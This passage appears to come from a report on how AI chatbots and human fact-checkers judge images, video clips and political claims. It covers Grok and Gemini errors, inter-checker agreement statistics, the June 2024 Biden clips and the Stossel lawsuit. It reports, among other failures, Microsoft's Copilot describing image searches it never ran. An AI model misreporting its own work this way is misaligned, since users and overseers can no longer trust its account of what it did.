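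A chatbot that failed to find an authentic image could wrongly label it fake. GPT-5 did not find a Reuters photograph from Gaza in reputable outlets, although they had published it. It labelled the photograph AI-generated on the grounds that those outlets would have published such a striking scene. In another case, Microsoft's Copilot listed reverse image searches and other checks that it had never run, so users can't rely on a chatbot's own account of its search.

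The Tow Center's sample was small, and the chatbots it tested are now old. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, published a newer analysis in August 2026. Over five months from February, its reporters put neutrally worded questions to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims they were checking, just before publishing their articles and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some of the errors involved several models.

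About a third of the errors before publication concerned real footage. For example, several models mistook videos of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 for videos of the May 2026 march, and some accepted footage of a gas explosion in Russia as a fire in Belfast. Most of the other errors involved fake pictures that a model accepted as real. Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its list.

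Gemini 3.1 Pro made a different kind of mistake with miscaptioned footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. It labelled the video AI-generated both before and after Full Fact published its article. A test that recorded only "misleading" or "honest" could have marked the model correct, because the post was misleading. But the model's explanation was false, and anyone who found the original video could have used it to discredit the whole correction.

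OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had sometimes supplied links to posts instead of the images or videos. These objections are reasonable, since a system that can't open a video has little chance of identifying it. Google also objected to the developer connection and said the models were out of date. This last criticism applies more to the two Gemini 2.5 models than to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to Google's latest generation at the time.

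Google also reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later test, but Full Fact's articles were online by then. Full Fact had seen several chatbots correct their answers by citing those articles, so Google's test doesn't show how well Gemini would have judged the claims before anyone had checked them.

Grok made both kinds of error about a fire near Glasgow Central Station in March 2026. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes how the chatbot accepted a false caption on a video of the fire (a miss) and repeatedly labelled a genuine photograph of it as AI-generated (a false alarm).

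### How the "No Kings" error spread

Two AI systems raised false alarms about MSNBC's aerial video of the "No Kings" protest in Boston on 18 October 2025, and these appeared to support each other. One system, an AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle, misdated the footage to 2017, though its draft note accepted that the new rally had been large. A screenshot in Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) shows the draft marked "Not shown on X. Needs ratings."

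The draft had three links about protests in Boston in 2017. None supported the claim that the aerial footage was old, according to BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, quoted by The Alaska Current (2025). The program had apparently confused two similar events. Grok then repeated the false date, and BBC Verify traced its answers to the unapproved draft.

People shared screenshots of both the draft note and Grok's replies. One widely seen post attributed the accusation against MSNBC to unnamed "analysts" and called the broadcast the biggest fraud in American history. Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017". A reader who saw the note, Grok's answer and Cruz's post might have taken them for three independent sources, but the answer and the post probably both originated from the faulty note.

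Other recordings from the same day could have settled the question. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, rated the claim false and noted that four television stations in the Boston area and one in New Hampshire had broadcast similar aerial views of the protest. Comparing its 2017 pages with that coverage would have given the note writer good reason to abandon the draft.

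X's voting system never approved the note, but some users could still see and copy the draft. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, told CJR that this was the first unrated note Rubinson could remember spreading a false claim in this way.

Grok raised a similar false alarm in August 2025 about a photograph of a starving child in Gaza. It identified her as a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018. She was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, and Omar al-Qattaa of AFP had taken the picture in Gaza City on 2 August. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) reported in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that people then accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. Grok eventually corrected the error in one reply but repeated it in others the next day.

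Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the photograph in Yemen, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles. Something specific to Grok therefore can't fully explain the error.

### When text overrides the picture

One cause of such errors is that vision-language models often trust text over what they can see. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* with multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs. They began with 2,000 questions and kept the 920 that all 11 models answered correctly. For each, they chose a plausible wrong answer and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for it.

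In one photograph, which stayed the same throughout, the highest bird is in flight. The false messages said it was sitting. One only repeated this claim, while another argued that the bird's wings were folded. Others claimed expertise in image processing or appealed to emotion.

After a single message supporting a wrong answer, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6% of its correct answers, GPT-4o kept 69.9% and GPT-4o-mini kept 16.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score may overstate its resistance, since it wrote the messages. GPT-4o resisted most of the false arguments but kept only 26.4% of its correct answers when the message just repeated the wrong answer.

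A written warning to check the image carefully raised the average accuracy of the four commercial models by only 4.4 to 8.6 points. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and newer models may resist false text better. The messages were also more forceful than most captions because they contained direct instructions on which answer to give.

The experiment is still relevant to real posts because the correct answer was visible in every photograph, whereas a caption like "Marseille tonight" is harder to reject because the picture may contain nothing that contradicts it. Text can also cause a model to raise a false alarm, as the hints of distortion did in the DeceptionDecoded test. A sensible precaution is to have the model describe what is visible before it is given the caption.

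### When a classifier ignores the picture

Some systems score well without using the picture. *NepOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) presents a test built from 545 images connected with misinformation in Nepal, each shown once with an accurate caption and once with a false one. A language model trained on the captions alone scored 94.65% on macro-F1, while the best model that also received the images scored 94.56%.

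Khatiwada then gave that second model the wrong images, and later plain black ones. At most one of its 228 answers changed in any run. The model had learned to judge the captions without using the pictures.

Much of its success came from punctuation. Of the accurate captions, 97.8% ended with a full stop or a danda (the vertical stroke that ends a Nepali sentence), compared with 10.8% of the false ones. A simple classifier that used punctuation and other features of style, such as the script, scored 92.5%. When Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the two larger models, their scores fell to 73.90% and 72.58%.

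The pictures didn't help partly because every image in the test appears with both a true and a false caption, so the image alone can't reveal the answer. A model could still have compared the picture with the caption, but it had an easier way to get a high score. The dataset is also small, and many of its images are screenshots of fact-checkers' graphics instead of the original photographs.

A general chatbot can't learn this kind of shortcut from a benchmark it wasn't trained on. The risk is greater for a moderation model that a company trains on its own labelled examples, because the accurate and misleading posts may come from different sources and differ in style. Khatiwada recommends testing a text-only model alongside any such system. Swapping the images is an equally easy test, and if the verdicts barely change, a high score is no evidence that the system can judge footage.

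## How often fact-checkers and AI systems disagree

Most accuracy figures for AI systems come from comparing their verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. Competent checkers can disagree about a clip like the clinic speech, so a model's score on it depends on whose verdict is treated as correct.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two checkers judge the same 100 clips. Each calls 80 of them misleading, and they give the same answer on 84.

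| | Second checker: misleading | Second checker: honest |
|---|---|---|
| First checker: misleading | 72 | 8 |
| First checker: honest | 8 | 12 |

Their raw agreement is 84%. But both call most clips misleading, so they would often agree even if neither watched anything. By chance alone, both would say "misleading" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of clips and "honest" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the checkers got beyond that level, as a share of the distance to perfect agreement:

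kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here 0.5 summarizes the checkers' agreement better than 84% does, because the second checker accepted only 12 of the 20 clips that the first called honest. If each checker had called 50 clips misleading, the same 84% would have given a kappa of 0.68, so kappas from studies with different mixes of material are hard to compare. Fleiss's kappa covers three or more judges. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can also count near misses on an ordered scale as partial agreement.

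### When two organisations check the same claim

Fact-checking organisations rarely examine the same claim. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker column on statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. The two overlapped on only about one statement in ten, which left 77 to compare. They agreed fairly often on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the "Half True" or "Mostly False" range.

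Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to find claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had rated between January 2016 and August 2022. Of 11,639 Snopes fact checks, 749 matched a PolitiFact fact check. The two organisations gave the same rating in 521 of these pairs and different ratings in the other 228. The researchers read those 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

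| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more labels | 98 | Snopes can rate a picture "Miscaptioned", a label PolitiFact lacks |
| Different focus | 59 | On a claimed 21% pay rise for Congress, Snopes said "False" and PolitiFact said "Mostly False" because office budgets had risen |
| The claims were not the same | 57 | "Five people died" in the Capitol riot, against "only one person died" that day |
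| Different dates | 13 | Snopes called a claim about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine "Unproven", and PolitiFact called it "False" three days later |
| A real contradiction | 1 | Whether the politician Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship |

The extra labels matter for footage because Snopes could rate the Porto fire clip "Miscaptioned" and PolitiFact could rate it "False" even if both found the same facts.

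Still, one contradiction in 749 claims overstates how closely Snopes and PolitiFact agree. The 59 differences in focus concern what a claim implies, which is also what determines whether the clinic speech misleads. If these count as disagreements and the 57 mismatched pairs are excluded, the two fact-checkers differed on about 9% of the remaining 692 claims. The sorting also involved judgement. According to the study's appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement* (2023), the first author assigned the reasons and the team discussed conflicting assessments until everyone agreed.

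Nor were the two organisations always working independently. PolitiFact cited Snopes's article in its own check of the DMX claim.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how PolitiFact and the Post judged Donald Trump's statements during his first term as president. The Post's database of false and misleading claims included 77.4% of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse, but only one of 64 that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact ratings, Snopes had checked eight of the same statements and FactCheck.org had checked 21, and neither contradicted PolitiFact on whether a statement was true.

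The Post and PolitiFact agreed much less on how bad a false statement was. The Post awards up to four "Pinocchios", and the correlation between these and PolitiFact's ratings was 0.451, where 1 would be a perfect match. They agreed almost perfectly on the statements PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", its harshest label. For half-truths, the number of Pinocchios looked close to random. The Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. PolitiFact rated the claim "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land.

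The study's design probably makes agreement on truth look higher than it was. The Post's database held only statements that the Post had faulted, so a statement that PolitiFact called half true and the Post considered fair would be missing. Of the statements PolitiFact rated half true, 35.3% were missing, compared with about 20% of those it rated more harshly. Some of the missing statements may reflect disagreements that the study could not detect. The database also left out statements rated one Pinocchio, which the Post gives for omissions and exaggerations without outright falsehoods and would probably give the clinic speech.

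### When several checkers judge the same articles

Hiring several checkers to judge the same material gives a better measure of disagreement, because none of them can skip the hard cases. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles selected by Facebook's systems, which favoured articles that were widely shared, likely to be false, or about civic or health topics. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article and rated it true, misleading or false, or said they couldn't tell.

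All three checkers gave the same rating to 49.3% of the articles, only two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Two checkers picked at random would therefore have matched on about 63% of articles. Fleiss's kappa was 0.38, which the researchers describe as only "fair" agreement. The checkers also scored each article's accuracy in more detail, and those scores correlated at 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest.

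These results show much less agreement than the comparison of Snopes and PolitiFact did. Fact-checking organisations tend to publish on claims they think they can settle, whereas Facebook's systems selected articles regardless of whether their claims could be settled. An article may also contain several claims, which two fact-checkers can reasonably weigh differently.

Researchers studying fresh news may have no published fact checks to use. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) needed verdicts on articles that had only just appeared, so they hired six professional fact-checkers from national media organisations to rate each article at about the same time as the study's participants. They took the most common answer as correct, but that answer alone doesn't show whether the checkers were unanimous or split.

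### Why the middle of the scale is the problem

PolitiFact uses "half true" for statements that are partly accurate but leave out important details. A post of the clinic speech with an accurate caption would probably get this rating, which is one of those on which fact-checkers agree least. The Porto fire footage would be rated "false", where they agree most. High overall agreement between fact-checkers is therefore good evidence that their verdicts on miscaptioned footage are reliable, but much weaker evidence that their verdicts on deceptive edits are.

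AI models show the same pattern. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study by Lenz Research, which runs a fact-checking platform, tested five models with web search on 997 user-submitted claims. The models included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.5. All five chose the same verdict on only 37% of claims. The table covers claims on which at least three models agreed.

| Majority verdict | Claims | All five models agreed |
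|---|---|---|
| True | 502 | 54% |
| Mostly true | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly false | 76 | 11% |
| False | 148 | 51% |

Some of this comes from the scale itself. A model that is slightly too harsh or too lenient can move off "mixed" in either direction, but off "true" in only one. Most disagreements were also small. The furthest-apart verdicts were one step apart on the scale for 40% of all claims, and one model rated the claim "true" while another rated it "false" for only 3%. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, just below the 0.80 researchers conventionally want before relying on such ratings.

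Lenz had no human verdicts to compare with, so the study measures agreement, not accuracy. The platform rewrote each claim in neutral language before any model saw it. That would remove much of the framing that makes a selective clip misleading, so disagreement about real posts could well be higher. The models were also not allowed to abstain.

People can disagree about whether a verdict is mixed. In *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) had two people read 100 of Grok's replies and record whether Grok called the post true, called it false, gave a mixed answer or declined to judge. They agreed on 84% of the replies (kappa 0.76). When both thought Grok had taken a side, they agreed on which side 99% of the time.

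### The evidence on clips

The studies of human checkers described so far mostly concern written statements and articles, and there is little direct evidence on clips. For the first stage of the AMMeBa survey, Dufour and colleagues kept 249,293 annotations, an average of 1.8 per claim, so more than one rater examined many of the claims. But the raters were cataloguing published fact checks, not deciding whether a clip misled, so even perfect agreement among them would not show that independent checkers would reach the same verdict on the clinic speech. Even this simpler task was difficult, and the researchers discarded another 88,430 annotations for reasons that included revised instructions and inaccurate raters.

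The human annotators who tested the VERITAS scores had also read a professional's conclusion first. The Joe Biden clip that checkers tagged inconsistently is closer to a direct test, but it is only one case. The checkers also seem to have disagreed only about what to call the fault.

No published study seems to have measured how often several checkers agree when given the same set of trimmed speeches and the full recordings. They would probably agree often about what an editor had removed, and less often about whether the removal mattered.

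### How Grok and Perplexity compare with people

Renault and colleagues measured agreement on posts that X users had asked chatbots to check. When both Grok and Perplexity rated a post, their ratings matched 52.6% of the time. On 13.6% of posts, one bot's rating was "true" and the other's was "false".

Wack and Warren found much higher agreement when they looked only at clear verdicts. They took a sample of Grok's replies from January and February 2026 and had a Perplexity model judge the same posts. Where it could reach a conclusion, the Perplexity model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. When Grok had given a mixed verdict, the Perplexity model judged 100 of 167 claims accurate. Much of the disagreement between the two systems is about posts that at least one of them rated as mixed.

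Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok's bot and human checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's bot and human checkers | 57.7% |
| Human checkers with one another | 64.0% |

Both bots agreed with the human checkers significantly less than the checkers agreed with one another. The versions of Grok offered to developers through a programming interface (API) did better than the bot on X. Their agreement with people did not differ significantly from the human level, though a sample of 100 posts is too small to rule out a modest gap. The results show that a company's public chatbot can perform worse than the models it sells to developers. When OpenAI complained that Full Fact had tested ChatGPT through an API, it assumed that the public product would do better, but Grok's public bot did worse.

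The gap has since narrowed in a larger sample. Wack and Warren report that in the September 2026 version of the study, three hired checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3's ratings matched a checker's 57.9% of the time, and the checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap narrowed mostly because agreement among the checkers fell by almost five percentage points. The new version also lowers the count of fact-check requests to 1,555,275.

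In Wack and Warren's data, only 5% of the requests that Grok answered were about whether an image or video was authentic, a category that included false context. Almost 90% were about whether a stated fact was true. The evidence on footage consists mainly of reports of individual failures. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inaccurate and conflicting answers that Grok gave while recycled war footage and AI-generated depictions of strikes were circulating.

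The bots also disagree with community notes. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that in the first version of the Renault study, the bots judged 21 to 28% of posts true even though community notes had deemed them misleading. Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of the notes displayed on posts Grok had called true did not dispute the central claim, but addressed framing, missing context, outdated information or side details. Under a post of the clinic speech, Grok could accurately reply that the mayor said those words while a note accurately supplied the mayor's next sentence.

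Users who ask Grok for fact checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity. Users from both parties ask more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots also rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, which has several possible explanations.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact checks had about the same effect on the accuracy of people's beliefs as professional fact checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the verdict, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's verdicts but not to Perplexity's. People who trust a correct verdict will presumably trust a wrong one too. On the 13.6% of posts where the bots contradict each other, a reader's belief may depend on which bot someone asked.

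### What human disagreement means for a model's score

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest score that a model could reach. A simplified calculation shows why this is too low. Suppose that every clip is either misleading or honest, and that each checker is right with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

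agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If two checkers agree 64% of the time, *q* is about 0.76. A model as reliable as a checker would also match one 64% of the time. A model that was right about every clip would match a checker whenever the checker was right, which is 76% of the time, so it would appear to get almost a quarter of the clips wrong if it were scored against a single checker's verdicts. If the answer key were the majority verdict of three such checkers, the key would be right about 86% of the time, and the perfect model would score about 86%.

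A model that scored well above 76% against one such checker would be suspect, because it would have to be reproducing some of that checker's mistakes, perhaps because it had access to the published verdicts. Real checkers also share some mistakes, since they read the same sources and sometimes each other's work, so the true *q* could be lower than calculated.

Allen and colleagues found something similar with ordinary people. They recruited politically balanced groups to rate each article after reading only its headline and opening lines. Once a group had 22 members who could see the publisher's name, its average rating correlated with the checkers' average at 0.66, compared with 0.62 between individual checkers. A score can therefore exceed the agreement between individual experts, but this does not make 22 amateurs better than a professional, because averaging cancels out individual quirks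 in both the group's ratings and the checkers'.

The same study separates agreed cases from disputed ones, which is a better way to report results. Given one true article and one that was not, large groups rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time when the three checkers had been unanimous, and 74 to 78% of the time when they had disagreed. A model that fails on clips where every checker agrees has a serious problem, but failures on disputed clips may mean very little.

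Rating scales with many labels make the problem worse. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Each model had to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels the claim had received, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. A model that rates a claim "half true" when PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" is marked wrong, even though another fact-checking organisation might have chosen the same label as the model. Such a test therefore partly measures how well a model imitates PolitiFact's rating habits.

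On questions of fact, a model can be right when all the checkers are wrong. If five people accept the pension clip as continuous, and a model finds the 1,950 missing words in the full transcript, the recording proves the model right and the answer key should change. A model that had found good evidence against the DMX claim on the day Snopes called it "Unproven" would also have lost a point, even though PolitiFact endorsed its answer three days later. But a model that contradicts every checker is usually wrong, so someone has to read the evidence it cites before giving it credit.

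Even the full recording cannot settle whether the sentence cut from the mayor's clip matters enough to make the clip misleading. If six of ten fact-checkers say it does, a model that agrees with the other four is not clearly wrong. It would be fairer to record the six-to-four split in the answer key and measure how closely the model's confidence matches it. An answer key with only the label "misleading" would lead readers of the score to think the question was settled.

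Replacing the human checkers with a panel of models does not remove the difficulty. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that agreement between models, or between repeated answers from the same model, is an unreliable sign that they are correct. Grok repeated the AI note writer's false date of 2017 for the Boston protest, so a panel of those two systems would have agreed on the wrong year.

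## Accusations that labels favour one political side

Fact-checkers disagree most about footage that leaves something out, so people who dislike a verdict on such footage can easily blame the checker's politics. In the United States, the complaint comes mainly from Republicans, who say that platforms and fact-checkers penalise them more than Democrats. Several studies have found that Republicans do receive more penalties and corrections. That could mean that platforms and fact-checkers are biased, that Republicans post more misleading material, or both.

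### The Biden clips of June 2024

In June 2024, five months before the presidential election, a series of clips seemed to show that President Joe Biden, then 81, was confused or frail. RNC Research, an X account run by the Republican National Committee and Donald Trump's campaign, was often among the first to post them.

A 13-second clip from the D-Day anniversary in Normandy on 6 June shows Biden bending as if to sit, then pausing halfway when nobody else sits. RNC Research captioned it "Awkward", and the Fox News host Jeanine Pirro wrote that Biden was trying to sit in an imaginary chair. Asiedu and Swann (2024), of PolitiFact, compared the clip with the full video, in which everyone on stage sits down seconds after the clip ends. Black chairs are visible even in the clip, so a careful viewer could have rejected Pirro's claim without finding the full video.

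On 13 June, during a skydiving display at the G7 summit in Italy, Biden appeared to drift away from the other leaders until Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, fetched him for a photograph. Cercone (2024), in *Video at G7 shows Biden talking to skydivers, not wandering off*, found longer footage and a second camera angle that show parachutists on the grass to Biden's left. Biden had turned to speak to them and gave a thumbs up. The New York Post cropped the picture more tightly than the RNC had, removing a skydiver, and called Biden the "Meander in Chief" on its front page. A community note on the newspaper's post pointed out the crop.

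The third clip is harder to judge. It shows Biden standing still on stage at a Los Angeles fundraiser on 15 June before former President Barack Obama takes his arm and they walk off. The New York Post reported that Biden "appeared to freeze up", according to the BBC's *White House slams 'bad faith' viral clips of Biden*. Associated Press' *Biden's pause as he left a star-studded LA fundraiser becomes a target* describes longer footage in which Biden waves, claps and points at the audience before standing still for about seven seconds.

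The AP concluded that Biden had paused amid applause. But the longer footage came from Biden's campaign, and the explanations came from people on his side or involved in the event. The explanations also differed slightly. The White House said Biden was taking in the applause, while a spokesperson for Jimmy Kimmel, the evening's host, said Biden was trying to hear people shouting from the front rows.

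On 17 June a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the spread of videos edited to make Biden look frail. According to The American Presidency Project's transcript, she said reporters had called them "cheap fakes" and that the term was exactly right. She said Biden's critics had made them "in bad faith", and that some attacked Biden for thanking troops. She accused Republicans of using the videos to avoid discussing Biden's record. Later in her answer she called them "deep fakes", which was wrong because nobody had used AI to make them.

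Trump's campaign responded by defining a cheap fake as "any unedited video of Joe Biden's cognitive decline" that the administration wanted to hide. Swann (2024) notes that researchers had coined the term in 2019 with a quite different meaning. The campaign's definition doesn't fit the New York Post's cropped video or the D-Day clip, which stopped just before everyone sat down.

The accusation is stronger for the fundraiser clip. Biden did stand still and Obama did take his arm, so the word "fake" wrongly suggests that neither happened. One Instagram video complained that the White House was calling "raw footage" fake. The researchers' definition covers unaltered footage, but few viewers would know that.

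Trump's campaign soon used the term in much the same way. On 20 June, Biden's campaign posted a montage of clips, with their original sound, in which Trump looked lost or confused. Trump's campaign called it a cheap fake without giving specific evidence.

Misleading footage hurt Trump too, even before the *Panorama* edit. In early June 2024, social media users shared a photograph of Trump holding his son Donald Trump Jr.'s hand as proof that he needed help to leave a stage. The picture came from a 2023 rally, according to NewsNation's *‘Cheap fakes,’ explained*. Biden faced almost the same accusation over the fundraiser.

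### What Biden's later troubles show about the clips

Biden performed so badly in a televised debate on 27 June that many Democrats urged him to withdraw, and he left the race in July. Evidence of earlier problems also emerged. Lee, Zeleny and colleagues reported for CNN that Biden's appearance and manner had worried donors at the Los Angeles fundraiser, and one attendee called him "less cogent than usual". *Biden at 81*, an AP report published by ABC News in July 2024, said that people who regularly saw Biden found him often sharp but sometimes confused, especially later in the evening.

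Whether or not Biden was in decline, the parachutists were standing there at the G7 summit and the chair was there at the D-Day ceremony. A fact-checker who called those clips misleading in June was right and had no reason to withdraw the verdict in July.

The fundraiser clip is different because the dispute is about why Biden stopped. Reports that he seemed unwell that evening make confusion a more plausible explanation but don't prove it, since even a tired man may pause to enjoy applause. National Review's *Remember When Biden Was Perfectly Fine at the Hollywood Fundraiser?* (2024) mocked the AP for fact-checking the claim that Biden froze and Obama led him away, saying this "quite obviously had happened". That is fair if "froze" and "led away" mean that Biden stood still and Obama took his arm, but it goes too far if they mean that Biden was unable to leave by himself. An AI system should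 have confirmed the visible actions and taken no position on why Biden stopped.

*The Great Cheapfakes Caper*, a 2025 article looking back at the clips in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that some of the coverage of them was itself misleading. It said that Biden was in mental decline and that some of the videos offered as proof were worthless. Reporters who wrote only about the worthless videos could, without saying so, leave readers believing he was fine. As an example of a true but misleading statement, the article quotes a Washington Post sentence about "selectively edited clips" of Biden in Normandy.

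This is the same complaint that fact-checkers make about the clinic speech, but directed at fact-checkers. The two-list test supports it where an article suggested that concern about Biden's health rested on doctored videos, because that suggestion was false. Fact-checkers can avoid the problem by keeping the verdict narrow. For the G7 clip, "Biden was talking to parachutists who are outside this frame" corrects the error without implying anything about his health. Calling the clip a "cheap fake about Biden's age" encourages readers to dismiss the whole subject.

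### John Stossel's suit over "missing context"

John Stossel, a US journalist who publishes short videos on Facebook, sued over the "missing context" label. In September 2020 he posted "Government Fueled Fires", a video about that year's forest fires in California. In it, he accepted that climate change had made things worse but said that "bad policies were the biggest cause".

Facebook placed a "Missing Context" label over the video, with the line "Independent fact-checkers say the information could mislead people" underneath. Viewers who clicked through reached an article by Climate Feedback, a fact-checking site run by the French non-profit Science Feedback. The article rated the claim "Forest fires are caused by poor management. Not by climate change" as misleading.

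Stossel sued Meta and the fact-checkers for defamation in 2021. According to the order in *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), he argued that the "Missing Context" label and the article together attributed to him a claim he had never made, since his video said that climate change played a part. He did not object to the label itself. He also sued over a "Partly False" label on a second video, "Are We Doomed?", which questioned what he called climate alarmism.

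Stossel alleged that the fire video had nearly 1.2 million views before the label and almost none afterwards. He sought more than $1 million for his losses and more than $1 million in punitive damages, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

Meta argued that its labels were "protected opinion", in a filing quoted by The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet. Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi agreed in October 2022 that the statements were opinion and dismissed the case without allowing Stossel to amend it. US defamation law requires a false statement of fact, and the judge gave three main reasons why the fire label and article contained none about Stossel:

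- The label expressed the checkers' subjective judgement about how accurate and reliable the content was.
- The article attributed the disputed claim to the video and not to Stossel personally, and a reviewer could reasonably think the video made it.
- The article disclosed the facts behind its conclusion, and Stossel did not say that any of them were false.

She also treated "Partly False" and the accompanying phrase "factual inaccuracies" as opinion. This is less convincing, since most readers would take "factual inaccuracies" to mean that someone had found verifiable errors.

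Critics of labelling can make a strong argument from this ruling. Facebook presented the label as the finding of independent fact-checkers, but Meta defended it in court as an opinion that nobody could prove false. Facebook also told Stossel that fewer people were seeing the video because of its "Missing Context" rating, an effect that an ordinary opinion does not have. Yet the programme description quoted in the order mentions reduced distribution only for content rated "False", "Altered" or "Partly False".

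"Opinion" here, however, means only a statement that nobody can prove true or false, and such a statement can still rest on good evidence. A correction that places the warehouse fire in Porto would be a statement of fact, and it would be false if the fire was in Marseille. Putting a "missing context" label on the clinic speech also requires judging whether the missing sentence matters, and a system that quotes the sentence lets viewers check that judgement.

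Stossel's objection to the wording also deserves more sympathy than it received in court. His video said climate change was not the main cause, while the claim under review said it was not a cause. Climate Feedback was answering several Facebook posts at once, which may explain the difference. AI systems often rewrite a post as a short claim before checking it, and they can lose a qualification in the same way. They should compare the rewritten claim with the speaker's exact words before giving a verdict.

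### Why unequal flags do not prove bias

An AI classifier that applies the same standard to every clip can still flag one party's clips more often than the other's. Suppose parties A and B each post 1,000 clips, of which 200 of A's and 100 of B's are misleading. The classifier has no information about who posted a clip. For each party, it correctly flags 80% of the misleading clips and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 200 of A's clips and 125 of B's.

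| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading clips, caught | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| Honest clips, wrongly flagged | 40 of 800 | 45 of 900 |
| Total flags | 200 | 125 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 36% |

Given these figures, Side A can complain that it receives 60% more flags, and Side B can complain that the flags on its clips are wrong almost twice as often. Yet an honest clip has the same 5% chance of being wrongly flagged whichever side posts it.

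The difference in wrong flags comes from the share of misleading clips on each side. If *m* is that share, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *m*) / [*f*(1 − *m*) + *cm*]

False alarms make up 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 20% of the flags for side A and 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.08) = 36% for side B. This share is higher when misleading clips are rarer.

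Correcting either imbalance creates another. To lower the share of B's flags that are wrong to 20% while still catching 80 misleading clips, the classifier would have to cut B's false alarms from 45 to 20. An honest clip from side A would then be more than twice as likely to be flagged as one from side B. To give both sides 200 flags by adding false alarms, the classifier would have to flag 120 of B's honest clips, more than 13% of them.

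But a biased classifier could produce the same totals. Suppose instead that each side posts 100 misleading clips and the classifier catches 80 from each, but wrongly flags 120 of A's honest clips and only 45 of B's. The totals are again 200 and 125, but now 60% of A's flags are wrong and its complaint is justified. Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell the fair classifier from the biased one. To do that, people whom both sides trust have to judge a sample of the clips again.

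### Who shares more misleading material

A 2024 *Nature* study by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues used judges whom Republicans would find harder to dismiss. According to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), the researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the US election in October 2020. Half had used the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

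The researchers then looked at the news sites each user had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated how trustworthy 60 such sites were. By either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that the balanced sample had 970 people, and that Trump supporters still shared far more low-quality links when only the Republicans' ratings counted. The difference in sharing is therefore hard to attribute to liberal raters.

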